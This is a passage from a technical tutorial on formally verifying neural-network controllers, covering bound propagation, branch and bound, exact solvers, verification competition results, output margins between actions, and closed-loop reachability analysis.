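Working backwards one layer at a time can give tighter bounds than early substitution, which takes less computation. Early substitution expresses each neuron's bounds directly in terms of the inputs as soon as the verifier reaches that neuron. Urban compares the two on a network whose last neuron is the difference of two others, both of which contain the same earlier neuron. If the verifier substitutes layer by layer, the shared neuron cancels and the range is [1, 4]. With early substitution, the shared neuron's lower and upper bounds are already different expressions, so nothing cancels and the range is [−1, 6].

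Working backwards from every neuron takes more computing time than using intervals. For a network with d layers of n neurons, it takes roughly d²n³ multiplications, while intervals take roughly dn². For an ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 neurons, that is a few million multiplications compared with about 13,000, and a computer does either almost instantly. The difference becomes serious for layers with thousands of neurons.

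No choice of α brings the bound on L below 3.0, because the upper line is the lowest straight line that stays above the ReLU on [−1, 1]. A tighter bound needs more information. One option is to add a *cutting plane*, an inequality that holds for every input but excludes part of the over-approximation. Here h₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ always holds, since x₁ is at most 1. Using it in place of the upper line gives L ≤ x₁ + 1.5 ≤ 2.5, the exact value. Another option is to approximate several neurons jointly. In an example that Urban reproduces, the inputs of two neurons satisfy |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 2. Treating the neurons separately gives h₁ + h₂ ≤ 0.5(z₁ + z₂) + 2, and treating them together lowers the constant from 2 to 1. Useful inequalities are hard to find in a large network, so tools rely mainly on splitting the problem.

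### Bounding tanh

Controllers that output continuous commands often end in tanh, a function that maps any number to the range from −1 to 1. The software then scales the result to the range of the motor or valve. Since tanh always increases, an input interval [l, u] becomes the output interval [tanh l, tanh u].

Straight-line bounds use the slope of the curve, which is 1 − tanh²(z). It is steepest at zero and flattens on both sides. Let s be the smaller of the slopes at l and u. The curve rises at least that steeply everywhere in between, so

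tanh(l) + s(z − l) ≤ tanh(z) ≤ tanh(u) + s(z − u).

For z in [−1, 1], s is 0.42 and the bounds are 0.42z − 0.34 and 0.42z + 0.34. A zonotope can use the same band, with 0.34 as the coefficient of a new noise term. If the range does not cross zero, the lines can be tighter because the curve bends only one way. Between 0 and 1, for example, the line joining the two ends lies below the curve and any tangent lies above it. With the tangent at 0.5, the gap between the lines is at most 0.1, compared with 0.68 for the range from −1 to 1.

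Splitting therefore helps with tanh too, but it never makes the bounds exact, since no piece of the curve is straight. Exact solvers for ReLU networks cannot handle tanh. If tanh appears only at the output, the developer can verify the network without that last step and adjust the requirement to match. For example, tanh(z) ≤ 0.5 is equivalent to z ≤ 0.549. If tanh appears in the hidden layers, the developer has to accept approximate bounds or retrain with ReLU, as Eliyahu and colleagues did for Aurora.

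### Branch and bound

*Branch and bound* splits an undecided problem into smaller cases and bounds each again. A typical verifier proceeds as follows:

1. Search for a counterexample. Starting from a random input in the region, *projected gradient descent* repeatedly moves the input in the direction that brings the output closest to a failure, and returns it to the region if it leaves.
2. If the search fails, bound the outputs. If the bounds satisfy the property, this case is finished.
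3. Otherwise, split the case in two and return to step 1 for each half.

The property is proved once every case is finished, and violated as soon as one case yields a counterexample. If time runs out first, the property stays undecided.

The verifier can split the input region. Halving the range of both inputs in the example gives four squares. The linear bound on L is largest in the square where both inputs lie between 0.5 and 1, where it is 2.75. Three rounds of halving reduce the largest bound to 2.5625, which proves that L < 2.6. But after n rounds the bound is 2.5 + 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, so this method never proves that L ≤ 2.5, even though that is true.

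The verifier can instead split on the sign of an unstable neuron's input. If x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂ and L = 2x₁ + 0.5, which is at most 2.5. If x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and L = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5, which is also at most 2.5. These two cases give the exact answer because a ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero.

In a larger network, each case has constraints such as z ≤ 0 that hold only for some inputs, and ordinary bound propagation does not use them. When the constraint is z ≤ 0, β-CROWN adds −βz, with β ≥ 0, to the upper bound. The bound remains valid because −βz cannot be negative when z ≤ 0, and the tool adjusts β to make the bound as low as possible.

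A network with k unstable neurons has at most 2ᵏ combinations of signs. The network is linear for each combination, so linear programming, a standard technique for optimising under linear constraints, can determine whether the property holds there. Splitting on neurons is therefore complete for ReLU networks, but with 300 unstable neurons the worst case is 2³⁰⁰ combinations. The method is practical only because good bounds usually eliminate most of them early.

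Marzari and colleagues list PyRAT and nnenum as sound but not complete, but the tools' developers describe both as complete for ReLU networks in the paper by Kaulen and colleagues.

### Exact solvers

Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for linear constraints. It treats z and h as separate variables for each neuron and at first ignores the requirement that h = max(0, z). Suppose it looks for an input with L ≥ 2.6 in the example. It might begin with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 0.1, which satisfies the linear constraints. But z₂ is 0, so h₂ should be 0 too. Reluplex tries to repair the mismatch by changing one of the two variables. Raising z₂ to 0.1 means lowering x₂ to 0.9, which reduces h₁ to 1.9. Then h₂ has to be 0.2 to keep L at 2.6, so z₂ and h₂ still differ by 0.1. After several failed repairs of the same neuron, Reluplex splits on its sign, finds that neither case has a solution,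 and reports that no counterexample exists. Many neurons never need a split, so Reluplex can avoid trying every combination.

Marabou (2019) succeeded Reluplex. It also computes bounds by passing sets through the network, supports piecewise-linear activation functions other than ReLU, and can split a problem across several processors.

*Mixed-integer programming* describes the same problem in a form that commercial optimisation software can solve. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with four constraints:

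h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These constraints force h = z if δ = 1 and h = 0 if δ = 0. The software first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. In the example, this gives L ≤ 3.0, the same as the linear bounds. It then tries δ = 0 and δ = 1 separately, which lowers the bound to 2.5. The constraints contain l and u, so tight bounds from a propagation method make the solver faster. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN uses this combination for smaller networks.

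Some tools now combine exact solving with bounding. NeuralSAT, for example, searches through combinations of neuron signs as a logic solver would, and uses bound propagation to rule combinations out. When it finds an impossible combination, it records the conflict so that it can skip other combinations that contain the same conflict.

### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. A method that could verify every such network quickly would therefore also give a fast way to solve thousands of other problems, such as scheduling and routing, that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

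The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. Each variable in the puzzle is true or false, and the solver must satisfy a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Write true as 1 and false as 0. The neuron max(0, x₂ − x₁ − x₃) then outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let the output y₁ be 1 minus the sum of all these neurons, so that y₁ ≥ 1 only if every clause holds. The inputs could also be fractions, so a second output y₂ rules these out. It is the sum of max(0, xᵢ) − max(0, 2xᵢ − 1) over all the variables, which is zero only if every xᵢ is exactly 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution if and only if some input gives y₁ ≥ 1 and y₂ ≤ 0. This network has a single hidden layer, so verification is hard even for shallow networks.

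NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and a trained controller may be much easier to verify. Tools can handle even networks built from such puzzles if the networks are small. Ladner and colleagues include 100 of these networks, with 2 to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all.

### What the tools can do

The annual competition is the best evidence of what current tools can solve, because the organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. The table lists the 2026 benchmarks closest to control, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. SuperSimple never splits a problem, so its column shows what linear bounds and a counterexample search can solve without splitting.

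| Benchmark | Inputs | Parameters | Problems | Decided by SuperSimple | Tools that decided all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu: collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 | 92 | 3 |
| cersyve: safety certificates for control tasks | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU: stability of a quadrotor | 6 | 275 | 80 | None | 2 |
| LinearizeNN: steering a taxiing aircraft by camera | 4 | 203,000 | 60 | 15 | 9 |
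| NN4Sys: database and video-streaming decisions | 1–308 | 33,000–37 million | 194 | 26 | 1 |

α,β-CROWN, which won in both 2025 and 2026, decided every problem in the table in both years. Progress since 2017 is clearest on ACAS Xu, where the original runs took from seconds to days and some never finished. The limit is now 116 seconds per problem. PyRAT, a tool based on zonotopes, needed between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds for each of the first 45 problems.

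The other tools have partly caught up. In 2025, α,β-CROWN was the only tool to decide all the cersyve problems and the only one with any results on LSNC-ReLU. In 2026, Vibecheck matched it on both. Vibecheck came second overall, decided only 56 fewer problems than the winner, and had no recorded wrong verdicts. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. PyRAT was third in both years, and NeuralSAT fell from second to fourth.

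Results on ACAS Xu also show how much splitting and tight bounds each contribute. Of its 186 properties, 139 are true. SuperSimple proved 54 of these with linear bounds and no splitting. Agate, an early version of a new tool, proved 85 by splitting the inputs and using only intervals. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN, which combine splitting with tighter bounds, proved all 139.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But with a limit of 100 seconds per problem, it decided only 123 of 200 problems on two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each. LSNC-ReLU has the smallest network in the table, yet only two tools solved it completely, and the others proved none of its 68 true properties.

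Verification tools still give wrong verdicts. Agate gave 955 in 2026, largely because of a bug in how it wrote out its counterexamples, but NeuralSAT also gave 94 and nnenum 58. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark designed to catch unsound tools with hidden counterexamples.

The counts also depend on how strictly the organisers check a counterexample, since rounding can differ between machines. Kaulen and colleagues scored the 2025 results twice, once with no tolerance and once with a tolerance of one millionth. Under the strict check, a tool called NNV had 190 correct proofs on one image benchmark and placed first. With the tolerance, 19 of those proofs counted as wrong and NNV scored zero. The 2026 results for an adaptive cruise controller show a similar ambiguity. α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, but there are only 50 problems, so at least one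 problem received both verdicts. The likely cause is a rule that gives full points for a counterexample that misses by a tiny margin, but does not penalise a tool that reports a proof for the same problem.

A tool can also earn points for a "proved" verdict without having a proof, because the organisers accept the verdict unless someone produces a valid counterexample. SobolBox, which only samples the network, received full marks on LinearizeNN, including credit for 59 proofs. Another tool, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 of the vision transformer problems, 77 more than the winner. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all problems with easily found counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well. An engineer who needs a dependable result should run two tools that work in different ways and check their records on benchmarks with known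 answers.

### Choosing a method

Whether to split on inputs or on neurons depends largely on the number of inputs. Halving each of five inputs four times produces about a million boxes, and so does halving each of twenty inputs once. For a controller that reads up to about six numbers, splitting the inputs is a good first choice, even if the network is large. The LinearizeNN networks, for example, contain an image generator as well as the controller, but they have only four inputs, and nine tools decided every problem. For a controller that reads a camera image or dozens of sensors, splitting on neurons is usually the only practical option. PyRAT splits inputs for small problems and neurons for larger ReLU networks.

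Intervals are worth using when boxes are very small, when the network is so large that anything else is too slow, or when the developer has trained the network to have tight interval bounds. They did badly on the control benchmarks, where Agate, even with splitting, proved nothing on cersyve, LSNC-ReLU or LinearizeNN. Zonotopes suit networks with few inputs, and they also help with closed-loop analysis because the output set preserves how each command depends on the state. Linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor are the best general choice, and Ladner and colleagues note that the best-performing tools work this way.

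Mixed-integer programming and Marabou are most useful for networks with at most a few hundred unstable neurons, especially when the property holds by only a small margin or the engineer wants the exact maximum of an output. Marabou does not appear in the results of either competition, so it is unclear how its current speed compares with that of the leading tools.

The developer can also make verification easier by choosing a narrower network. Ladner and colleagues report on two image classifiers that differ mainly in width. The narrower one is the earlier example with a certified accuracy of 66.04%. The wider one labels slightly more images correctly (85.37%), but α,β-CROWN timed out on 14.33% of its properties after 1,000 seconds each, compared with 6.58% for the narrower network. As a result, the wider network's certified accuracy is only 60.28%.

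## Comparing several outputs at once

The previous section bounded a single output, L, of a small network. If L and R are the scores for steering left and right, the controller steers left whenever L > R, so this is the property to verify. Separate bounds on the two scores cannot prove it, even when they are exact, because L ranges over [0.5, 2.5] and R over [0, 2], and these ranges overlap. The ranges alone do not rule out an input that gives L = 0.6 and R = 1.8. The formulas for the scores do, because L = h₁ + h₂ + 0.5 and R = h₁, so L exceeds R by h₂ + 0.5 on every input.

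Both ranges are already exact, so tighter bounds would not help. The ranges don't show which values of L and R occur together. Bounding the *output margin*, the difference between two outputs on the same input, solves this. In L − R, the shared term h₁ cancels and leaves h₂ + 0.5. Since h₂ lies in [0, 1], the margin lies in [0.5, 1.5], which proves the property.

### How a verifier bounds a margin

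The last layer of the example computes L from h₁ and h₂ with the weights (1, 1) and the constant 0.5, and R with the weights (1, 0) and no constant. Subtracting R's row from L's gives a row for L − R, with the weights (0, 1) and the constant 0.5. The verifier adds this row to the network as a new output and bounds it like any other. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes the general form, in which a requirement c·y ≥ b on the output vector y becomes a final layer with the weights c and the constant −b. If the lowest value of the new output is positive, the requirement holds by that margin.

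A verifier has to subtract R from L before computing bounds. If it first bounds L and R by intervals, it gets [0.5, 3.5] and [0, 2], and subtracting these gives [−1.5, 3.5]. With the merged row, even plain intervals give the exact answer.

Back-substitution starts from the margin's formula, h₂ + 0.5, and replaces h₂ with its lower line, α(x₁ − x₂). The margin is then at least 0.5 − α. Setting α = 0 gives a bound of 0.5, which proves the property, but α = 1 gives −0.5, which is too low to prove it. A slope that works well for one comparison can be useless for another, so it helps to adjust α separately for each margin.

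Zonotopes preserve the correlation between outputs through shared noise terms. The previous section found L = 1.75 + 0.75ε₁ + 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, and R is 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂. The difference L − R is 0.75 + 0.25ε₁ − 0.25ε₂ + 0.25ε₃, which lies in [0, 1.5]. This rules out R > L but not a tie. The lower bound is loose because the band around h₂ extends below zero. Adding the interval method's limit, h₂ ≥ 0, restores the lower bound of 0.5.

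Neurify, the verifier introduced in *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018), bounds the two outputs separately. It computes a linear lower bound for the preferred output and a linear upper bound for its rival, both in terms of the inputs, and subtracts the second from the first. Shared stable neurons cancel, but shared unstable ones do not, because the two bounds use different lines for the same neuron. If the inputs in the example ranged from −1 to 1, h₁ would be unstable and Neurify's lines would give a margin of at least −1.5, whereas the merged row would still give 0.5 because it removes h₁ before any approximation. Neurify closes such gaps by splitting on unstable neurons and passing each case to a linear solver.

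### Proving that an action is never chosen

"Never choose action 0" is harder, because different rivals may beat action 0 on different inputs. Take the robot with an obstacle ahead and suppose that it has one input x between −1 and 1, which describes how far the obstacle lies to the right. Its scores are

- forward: y₀ = 0
- left: y₁ = x + 0.1
- right: y₂ = −x + 0.1.

The other two outputs' margins over forward each range from −0.9 to 1.1, so neither is always positive. But forward never has the highest score, because the larger of the two margins is |x| + 0.1, which is always positive.

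Splitting the range of x at zero proves this. Left beats forward by at least 0.1 when x ≥ 0, and right does when x ≤ 0. The verifier only needs one output that beats forward throughout each piece, and it can be a different output for each.

The property can also be proved without splitting. The average of y₁ and y₂ is always 0.1, so for every x at least one of them is positive. More generally, the verifier can look for non-negative weights that sum to 1 and make the weighted average of the rivals' margins positive on the whole region. If all the scores are linear there, such weights exist whenever the property holds, by the duality theorem of linear programming.

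For nonlinear scores, there may be no such weights. Let y₁ = 1 − 3max(0, x) and y₂ = 1 − 3max(0, −x), with y₀ still 0. The larger of y₁ and y₂ is always 1. At x = 1, y₁ is −2 and y₂ is 1, so their weighted average is positive only if y₁ has a weight below one third. At x = −1 the two values swap, so y₁ needs a weight above two thirds. No fixed weights meet both conditions, but splitting the input range at x = 0 proves the property immediately.

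A verifier can find the average automatically if it builds the comparison into the network. Bunel and colleagues turn every "or" in a property into a unit that takes the maximum of its inputs, and handle "and" in a similar way. The maximum needs only one extra ReLU:

max(y₁, y₂) = y₁ + max(0, y₂ − y₁).

Replacing the ReLU by its lower line α(y₂ − y₁) gives (1 − α)y₁ + αy₂, an average of y₁ and y₂ weighted by α. In the robot example, α = 0.5 gives the bound of 0.1. A rule that only allows α = 0 or α = 1, such as DeepPoly's, bounds either the left or the right output alone and cannot complete the proof. A verifier that tunes α by gradient ascent can.

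*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) gives another encoding. For the robot, it amounts to requiring max(0, y₁ − y₀) + max(0, y₂ − y₀) > 0. The sum is positive exactly when at least one rival scores higher than forward. Otherwise it is zero, whether forward leads by a little or a lot. The maximum of y₁ − y₀ and y₂ − y₀ is more informative, because its value over a failing region shows how far forward is ahead.

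### How ProVe works

Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli built their 2021 tool, ProVe, for such comparisons. They call a requirement of the form "for every input in this box, yⱼ > yᵢ" a *safe-decision property*. ProVe does not compute margins. It bounds each output separately and relies on small boxes to pull the ranges apart:

1. Cut each box of inputs in two along one of the inputs.
2. Bound every output on every box by interval arithmetic.
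3. Compare the intervals. If y′ lies in [a, b] and y″ in [c, d], then b < c shows that y′ < y″ on the whole box.
4. Set aside the boxes on which the property is proved or fails throughout, and repeat with the rest.

For "never choose", it is enough that, in each box, one rival's lower bound exceeds the forbidden action's upper bound. ProVe therefore needs a single cut for the robot example. If each round halves both inputs, the L and R example takes three rounds and 73 boxes to separate every pair of intervals, whereas the merged row needs one box.

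The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so Corsi and colleagues designed ProVe for parallel computation. Each row of a matrix holds the limits of one box, and a single matrix multiplication produces both halves of every box. The boxes are independent, so a graphics processor can compute bounds for thousands of them at once. Plain intervals suit this design and work for any activation function that never decreases. ProVe keeps a list of the boxes on which the property fails, so it can report how much of the region fails. A simple controller can also search this list during operation.

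Some boxes stay undecided no matter how many times ProVe splits them, such as those where two scores cross. ProVe therefore stops splitting at a precision limit, ε. For a wheeled robot, Corsi and colleagues set ε to the precision of its distance sensor.

The limit also weakens the proof. The matrices printed in the paper split a box from a to b with midpoint m into [a, m − εb] and [m + εb, b]. Because the inputs lie between 0 and 1, every cut leaves an unchecked strip of width 2εb between the halves. ProVe's proofs do not quite cover the whole region, so an engineer who needs a sound result should make the halves meet.

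### ProVe's timings

Corsi and colleagues compared ProVe with Neurify on 15 properties of ACAS Xu: the ten described earlier and five more from Neurify's developers. ProVe took 1,163 seconds in total and Neurify took 25,527 (though its individual times add up to 25,489). The table shows selected results in seconds, alongside the times Wang and colleagues published for Neurify on their own server.

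| Property | Neurify, published in 2018 | Neurify, run by Corsi and colleagues | ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 1,037 | 345 |
| 2 | 16,492 | 19,352 | 340 |
| 4 | 55 | 114 | 132 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 11.5 |
| 8 | 33 | 412 | 11 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 0.1 | 8.8 | 8.9 |
| 15 | 92 | 1,137 | 8.2 |
| All 15 | 19,301 | 25,527 | 1,163 |

In total time, ProVe was 22 times faster than Neurify, but property 2 accounted for three quarters of Neurify's time. Without it, ProVe was about 7.5 times faster, and its median speed-up over the 15 properties was about 4. ProVe was slower on properties 4, 6, 11 and 12, although the difference on property 12 was only 0.04 seconds. Corsi and colleagues attribute the slower results to the time needed to load data onto the graphics processor, which outweighs the gain on easy problems.

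The comparison also mixes the effects of method and hardware, since ProVe ran on a graphics processor and Neurify on an ordinary one. Neurify also took about twelve times as long on properties 8 and 15 as in its developers' own tests. At its published speed, it would have been about 3 times slower than ProVe on property 8, instead of 37 times. The experiment shows that massive parallelism can make up for crude bounds on a network with five inputs, but not that comparing separate intervals is better than bounding margins.

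### Were earlier tools unsuitable?

Corsi and colleagues justify ProVe by arguing that earlier verifiers only check whether one output stays within an interval, so they cannot directly compare actions. They had made the same argument for a predecessor of ProVe in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), a paper on a surgical robot, repeats it. They concede that users can adapt the older tools by modifying the network, but object that this requires manual work and extra computation.

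The objection was weak even in 2021. Nine of the ten properties in the Reluplex paper compare outputs. *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) added the other five properties for ReluVal, Neurify's predecessor, and all five compare outputs. ReluVal decided all 15 properties, and so did Neurify in ProVe's timing table. Comparing outputs also adds very little computation. The last layer of an ACAS Xu network has five rows of 50 weights, and checking "always choose j" replaces them with four rows that compute the margins between j and each other output.

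Today the user need not modify anything, because the tool builds the margins from the comparisons in the VNN-LIB file. Marzari and colleagues, including Marchesini, write in a recent survey that ordinary verifiers can check action rankings directly.

Large input regions cause trouble, as ProVe's developers said, mainly because the bounds are loose. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2020) measured this in *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models using Semi-Formal Verification*, on a network whose output varied by only about 0.0091 over the whole input region. Neurify's bounds allowed a variation of 11, more than a thousand times the actual variation. ProVe's predecessor instead ran the network on sampled inputs and took the lowest and highest results. With 20 samples it found a variation of 0.0063, which was closer but unsound, because the samples missed part of the range.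 ProVe returned to sound intervals and tightened them by cutting the region into small boxes.

Agate is a more recent tool that works much like ProVe. It splits the input and uses plain intervals, but it first merges the property into the network. It proved far fewer ACAS Xu properties than the tools with tighter bounds, so an engineer with a new controller should start with a current verifier that bounds margins directly.

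### More than two actions, and ties

To prove that a network with k actions always chooses action j, the verifier can prove the k − 1 margins one at a time and split the input region differently for each. The action whose score is closest to j's usually determines how long the proof takes. Properties 5 and 11 of ACAS Xu concern the same network and inputs. Property 11 only requires "strong right" to beat "clear of conflict", and Neurify proved it in 0.6 seconds. Property 5 requires "strong right" to beat all four other advisories, and Neurify took 21 seconds to prove it.

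If the controller must choose from a permitted set A, the verifier solves one "never" problem for each action outside A, comparing that action only with the members of A. Property 8, for example, permits "clear of conflict" and "weak left", so it requires three problems, one for each of the other advisories, with two margins in each. Every margin changes sign because the lowest score wins in these networks.

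A margin of exactly zero is a tie, and tiny margins are almost as troublesome because the processor rounds numbers. Reluplex reported that 35 of 36 networks violate property 2, but Wang and colleagues found that two of those counterexamples were rounding errors on networks that satisfy the property. The tolerance for such errors in the 2026 competition is 0.0001, according to Ladner and colleagues.

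It is therefore safer to require a margin of at least some δ > 0, larger than any plausible rounding error. Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, as Roy and colleagues define it, allows arithmetic on outputs. If action 1 must beat action 0 by more than 0.001, the failure to search for is

```
(assert (<= (- Y[0,1] Y[0,0]) 0.001))
```

The right δ depends on the scale of the scores. For a Q-learning policy, the scores are expected returns, so a δ of 0.001 is negligible if returns are around 100 but may matter if all the scores lie within 0.01 of each other.

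### Action probabilities

Many policies turn their scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which gives action i the probability exp(yᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(yⱼ) over all actions. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so if the controller always takes the most probable action, the verifier can ignore softmax and check the margins between the raw scores.

If the controller draws its action at random, the size of the margins matters too. The probability of action 0 is

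p₀ = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(yᵢ − y₀)),

where the sum runs over the other actions. It depends on the scores only through their margins, so separate bounds waste information here as well. In the L and R example, the margin of 0.5 to 1.5 limits the probability of steering right to between 0.18 and 0.38. The separate ranges of L and R would allow anything from 0.08 to 0.82.

For such a controller, a proof that an action is never the most probable can be a weak guarantee. In the robot example, forward is never the most probable action, but its probability at x = 0 is 1/(1 + 2exp(0.1)), or 31%. This is the maximum because the average margin is 0.1 and the sum of two exponentials is at least twice the exponential of the average exponent. The probability of forward stays at or below 1% if one rival leads it by at least ln 99, about 4.6, on every input.

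In *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2022) verify policies of this kind over whole runs. They build a Markov decision process in which each probability is known only to lie within an interval.

### Joint limits on continuous commands

A network that outputs commands instead of scores raises the same difficulty. Take the car from the section on properties, whose speed v and curvature κ should satisfy v/30 + κ/0.03 ≤ 1 to keep the sideways acceleration below 4 metres per second squared. Suppose that on some region the network computes

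v = 25 − 20t and κ = 0.002 + 0.02t,

where t runs from 0 on a nearly straight road to 1 in a sharp bend. The car slows down as it turns more sharply, and v/30 + κ/0.03 is 0.9 for every t, so the property holds.

Bounding each output separately gives v between 5 and 25 and κ between 0.002 and 0.022. These ranges form a box that includes the top speed with the sharpest turn. At that corner, the left-hand side is 1.57 and the sideways acceleration would be 13.75 metres per second squared. The network never outputs this pair, and the true maximum sideways acceleration is only 2.9 metres per second squared.

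A margin is one kind of linear combination of outputs, and the same technique works here. The verifier adds a row with the weights 1/30 and 1/0.03, and t cancels. If the permitted commands form a polygon, or its equivalent in more dimensions, each side needs one row. Curved limits need an approximation. For instance, if a drone's horizontal thrust must stay within a circle, a regular octagon with its corners on the circle replaces the limit with eight linear conditions and excludes at most 8% of the permitted thrust in any direction.

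When a controller's final step is tanh, the engineer can tell which of two equally scaled outputs is larger by comparing their values before tanh, because tanh always increases. A limit on the sum of the outputs can't be checked this way, so the verifier has to bound the tanh curves for both outputs.

Instead of adding rows, a verifier can compute the shape of the whole output set. A zonotope keeps the correlation between commands. In the car example, with t = 0.5 + 0.5ε, it gives v = 15 − 10ε and κ = 0.012 + 0.01ε, and the shared ε cancels in the joint limit. Star sets, which the tools nnenum and NNV use, also write the outputs as a centre plus multiples of shared variables, but they allow any linear constraints on the variables, whereas a zonotope only confines each variable to [−1, 1]. For a ReLU network, a collection of polytopes (shapes with flat sides) can represent the output set exactly.

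Computing the whole output set is worthwhile when many properties share an input region. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) reports exact output sets for ACAS Xu networks. Properties 1 and 2 cover the same inputs, so the sets computed for the first could be reused for the second. But the method was slower than ReluVal on property 1, because the region is large and contains a great many small pieces, with the network linear only within each piece. For a single joint limit, an extra row usually takes less computation, and the verifier's approximations can be tailored to that limit.

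### One small network per output

Developers can also try to make the comparison easier by changing the policy. In *MAGNets*, Dey, Gangopadhyay and colleagues (2024) replace one large policy network with several very small ones. They first train a policy with a narrow extra layer just before the outputs, then train a separate small network to reproduce each neuron of that layer on states the original policy visited. The original output weights, which they call the Rule List, combine the small networks' results into action scores or commands.

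To verify the result, they divide the state space into a grid. For each cell, a tool called Sherlock computes the output range of every small network by mixed-integer programming, and the Rule List converts these ranges into ranges for the actions. Their example is MountainCar, in which a car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The state is the car's position and velocity, and the available actions are to push left, push right or do nothing. The grid has 18 × 14 = 252 cells. In most of them only one action is possible, but in some, two or more remain possible.

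Dey and colleagues propose splitting those cells until each has a single action. This cannot fully succeed, because the policy has to switch actions somewhere, and a cell that contains the switch has two possible actions. Other cells may stay ambiguous only because the analysis bounds each small network separately. This is the overlap problem from the start of this section, since even exact ranges for each network don't show which values occur together.

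The verifier can easily avoid part of the loss by subtracting one rule from the other before computing bounds. In the published rules for MountainCar, the second small network, M₂, has the coefficient −1.261 in the score for pushing left and −0.650 in the second score. If the verifier bounds the two scores separately, uncertainty about M₂ enters their difference with a weight of 1.911. If it subtracts the rules first, the weight is 0.611. To keep all the correlations, the engineer can treat the small networks and the Rule List as one network and bound its margins. For MountainCar, that network has only 64 hidden neurons.

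The smaller policy also performs worse on some tasks. Dey and colleagues tested 16 simulated tasks and report rewards within about 5% of the original on most of them and within 7 to 9% on a few others. On Acrobot, where a two-part arm has to swing itself up, the reward fell by 25%. The sizes of the narrow layer and the small networks need tuning by hand, and a poor choice can greatly reduce the reward. For the simulated walking robot Ant, the reward was 2,286 with four neurons in the narrow layer and 4,636 with fourteen, compared with 4,483 for the original policy. The small networks together have 11% as many parameters as the original on average, but 44% as many for the humanoid robot, which has 376 inputs.

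Any proof applies only to the small networks, so they must be the ones controlling the machine. Dey and colleagues argue that verifiers can rarely handle more than 300 to 400 neurons, but their original policies have only 64 to 256. The ACAS Xu networks are larger than these policies, and in the 2025 results of Kaulen and colleagues, tools usually solved each ACAS Xu problem within a minute. For tasks with few inputs, it is therefore better to try verifying the original policy first. Limited memory is a stronger reason to use the small networks. In tests on two tasks, they ran on an Arduino Uno, a very basic controller board, in about one to three milliseconds per decision, while the original policies did not fit into its memory.

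## Checking the controller together with the system it steers

A controller can satisfy its property on every decision and still fail over a run, because each action affects the next state. For example, let x be the signed distance from a target, and let each action u shift it, so that the next state is x′ = x + u. A reasonable property for a single decision is that u points towards the target, meaning that u is negative when x is positive and positive when x is negative. The controller u = −0.5x satisfies this property and halves the distance at every step. The controller u = −2.5x also satisfies it, but its next state is −1.5x, so a run that starts at 1 goes to −1.5, 2.25, −3.375 and so on, with the distance growing without limit.

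An engineer could add a limit on the size of u, but the right limit depends on the plant. If each action moved the state only a fifth as far, halving the distance would require u = −2.5x.

### Following a set of states through time

*Reachability analysis* computes, step by step, a set that contains every state the closed loop can be in:

1. Choose a set X₀ that contains every permitted starting state.
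2. Bound the actions the network can take on the current set Xₜ, using the same methods as for a single decision.
3. Bound the states to which the plant model can move from Xₜ under those actions and any disturbance. These bounds form the next set, Xₜ₊₁.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the last time step, T.
5. Test every set against the unsafe set B.

If no set overlaps B, no run that starts in X₀ enters B within T steps. An overlap leaves the property undecided. To prove that every run reaches a goal G, the verifier searches for a time step at which the whole set lies inside G. This test is stricter than the property, which lets runs reach G at different times.

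Each set is the starting point for the next, so errors compound. For example, if x′ = x + u with u = −0.5x and x starts in [1, 2], the action lies in [−1, −0.5]. Adding the two ranges gives [0, 1.5] for the next state, but the true range is [0.5, 1].

| Step | True range of x | Range when x and u are bounded separately |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [1, 2] | [1, 2] |
| 1 | [0.5, 1] | [0, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0.25, 0.5] | [−0.75, 1.5] |
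| 3 | [0.125, 0.25] | [−1.5, 1.875] |

The computed range grows by half at every step while the true range shrinks by half. After ten steps, the computed range is about 58 wide and the true one about 0.001. The first bounds on u are exact, so a better bound on the network would not help. The error comes from adding the highest x to the highest u, although the highest u occurs only at the lowest x.

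Keeping u as a function of x removes the growth. Substituting u = −0.5x before computing any bounds gives x′ = 0.5x, and the ranges are exact. A zonotope also keeps this dependence, by using the same noise term ε for both x and u. If x = 1.5 + 0.5ε, then u = −0.75 − 0.25ε, and their sum is 0.75 + 0.25ε, which lies in [0.5, 1].

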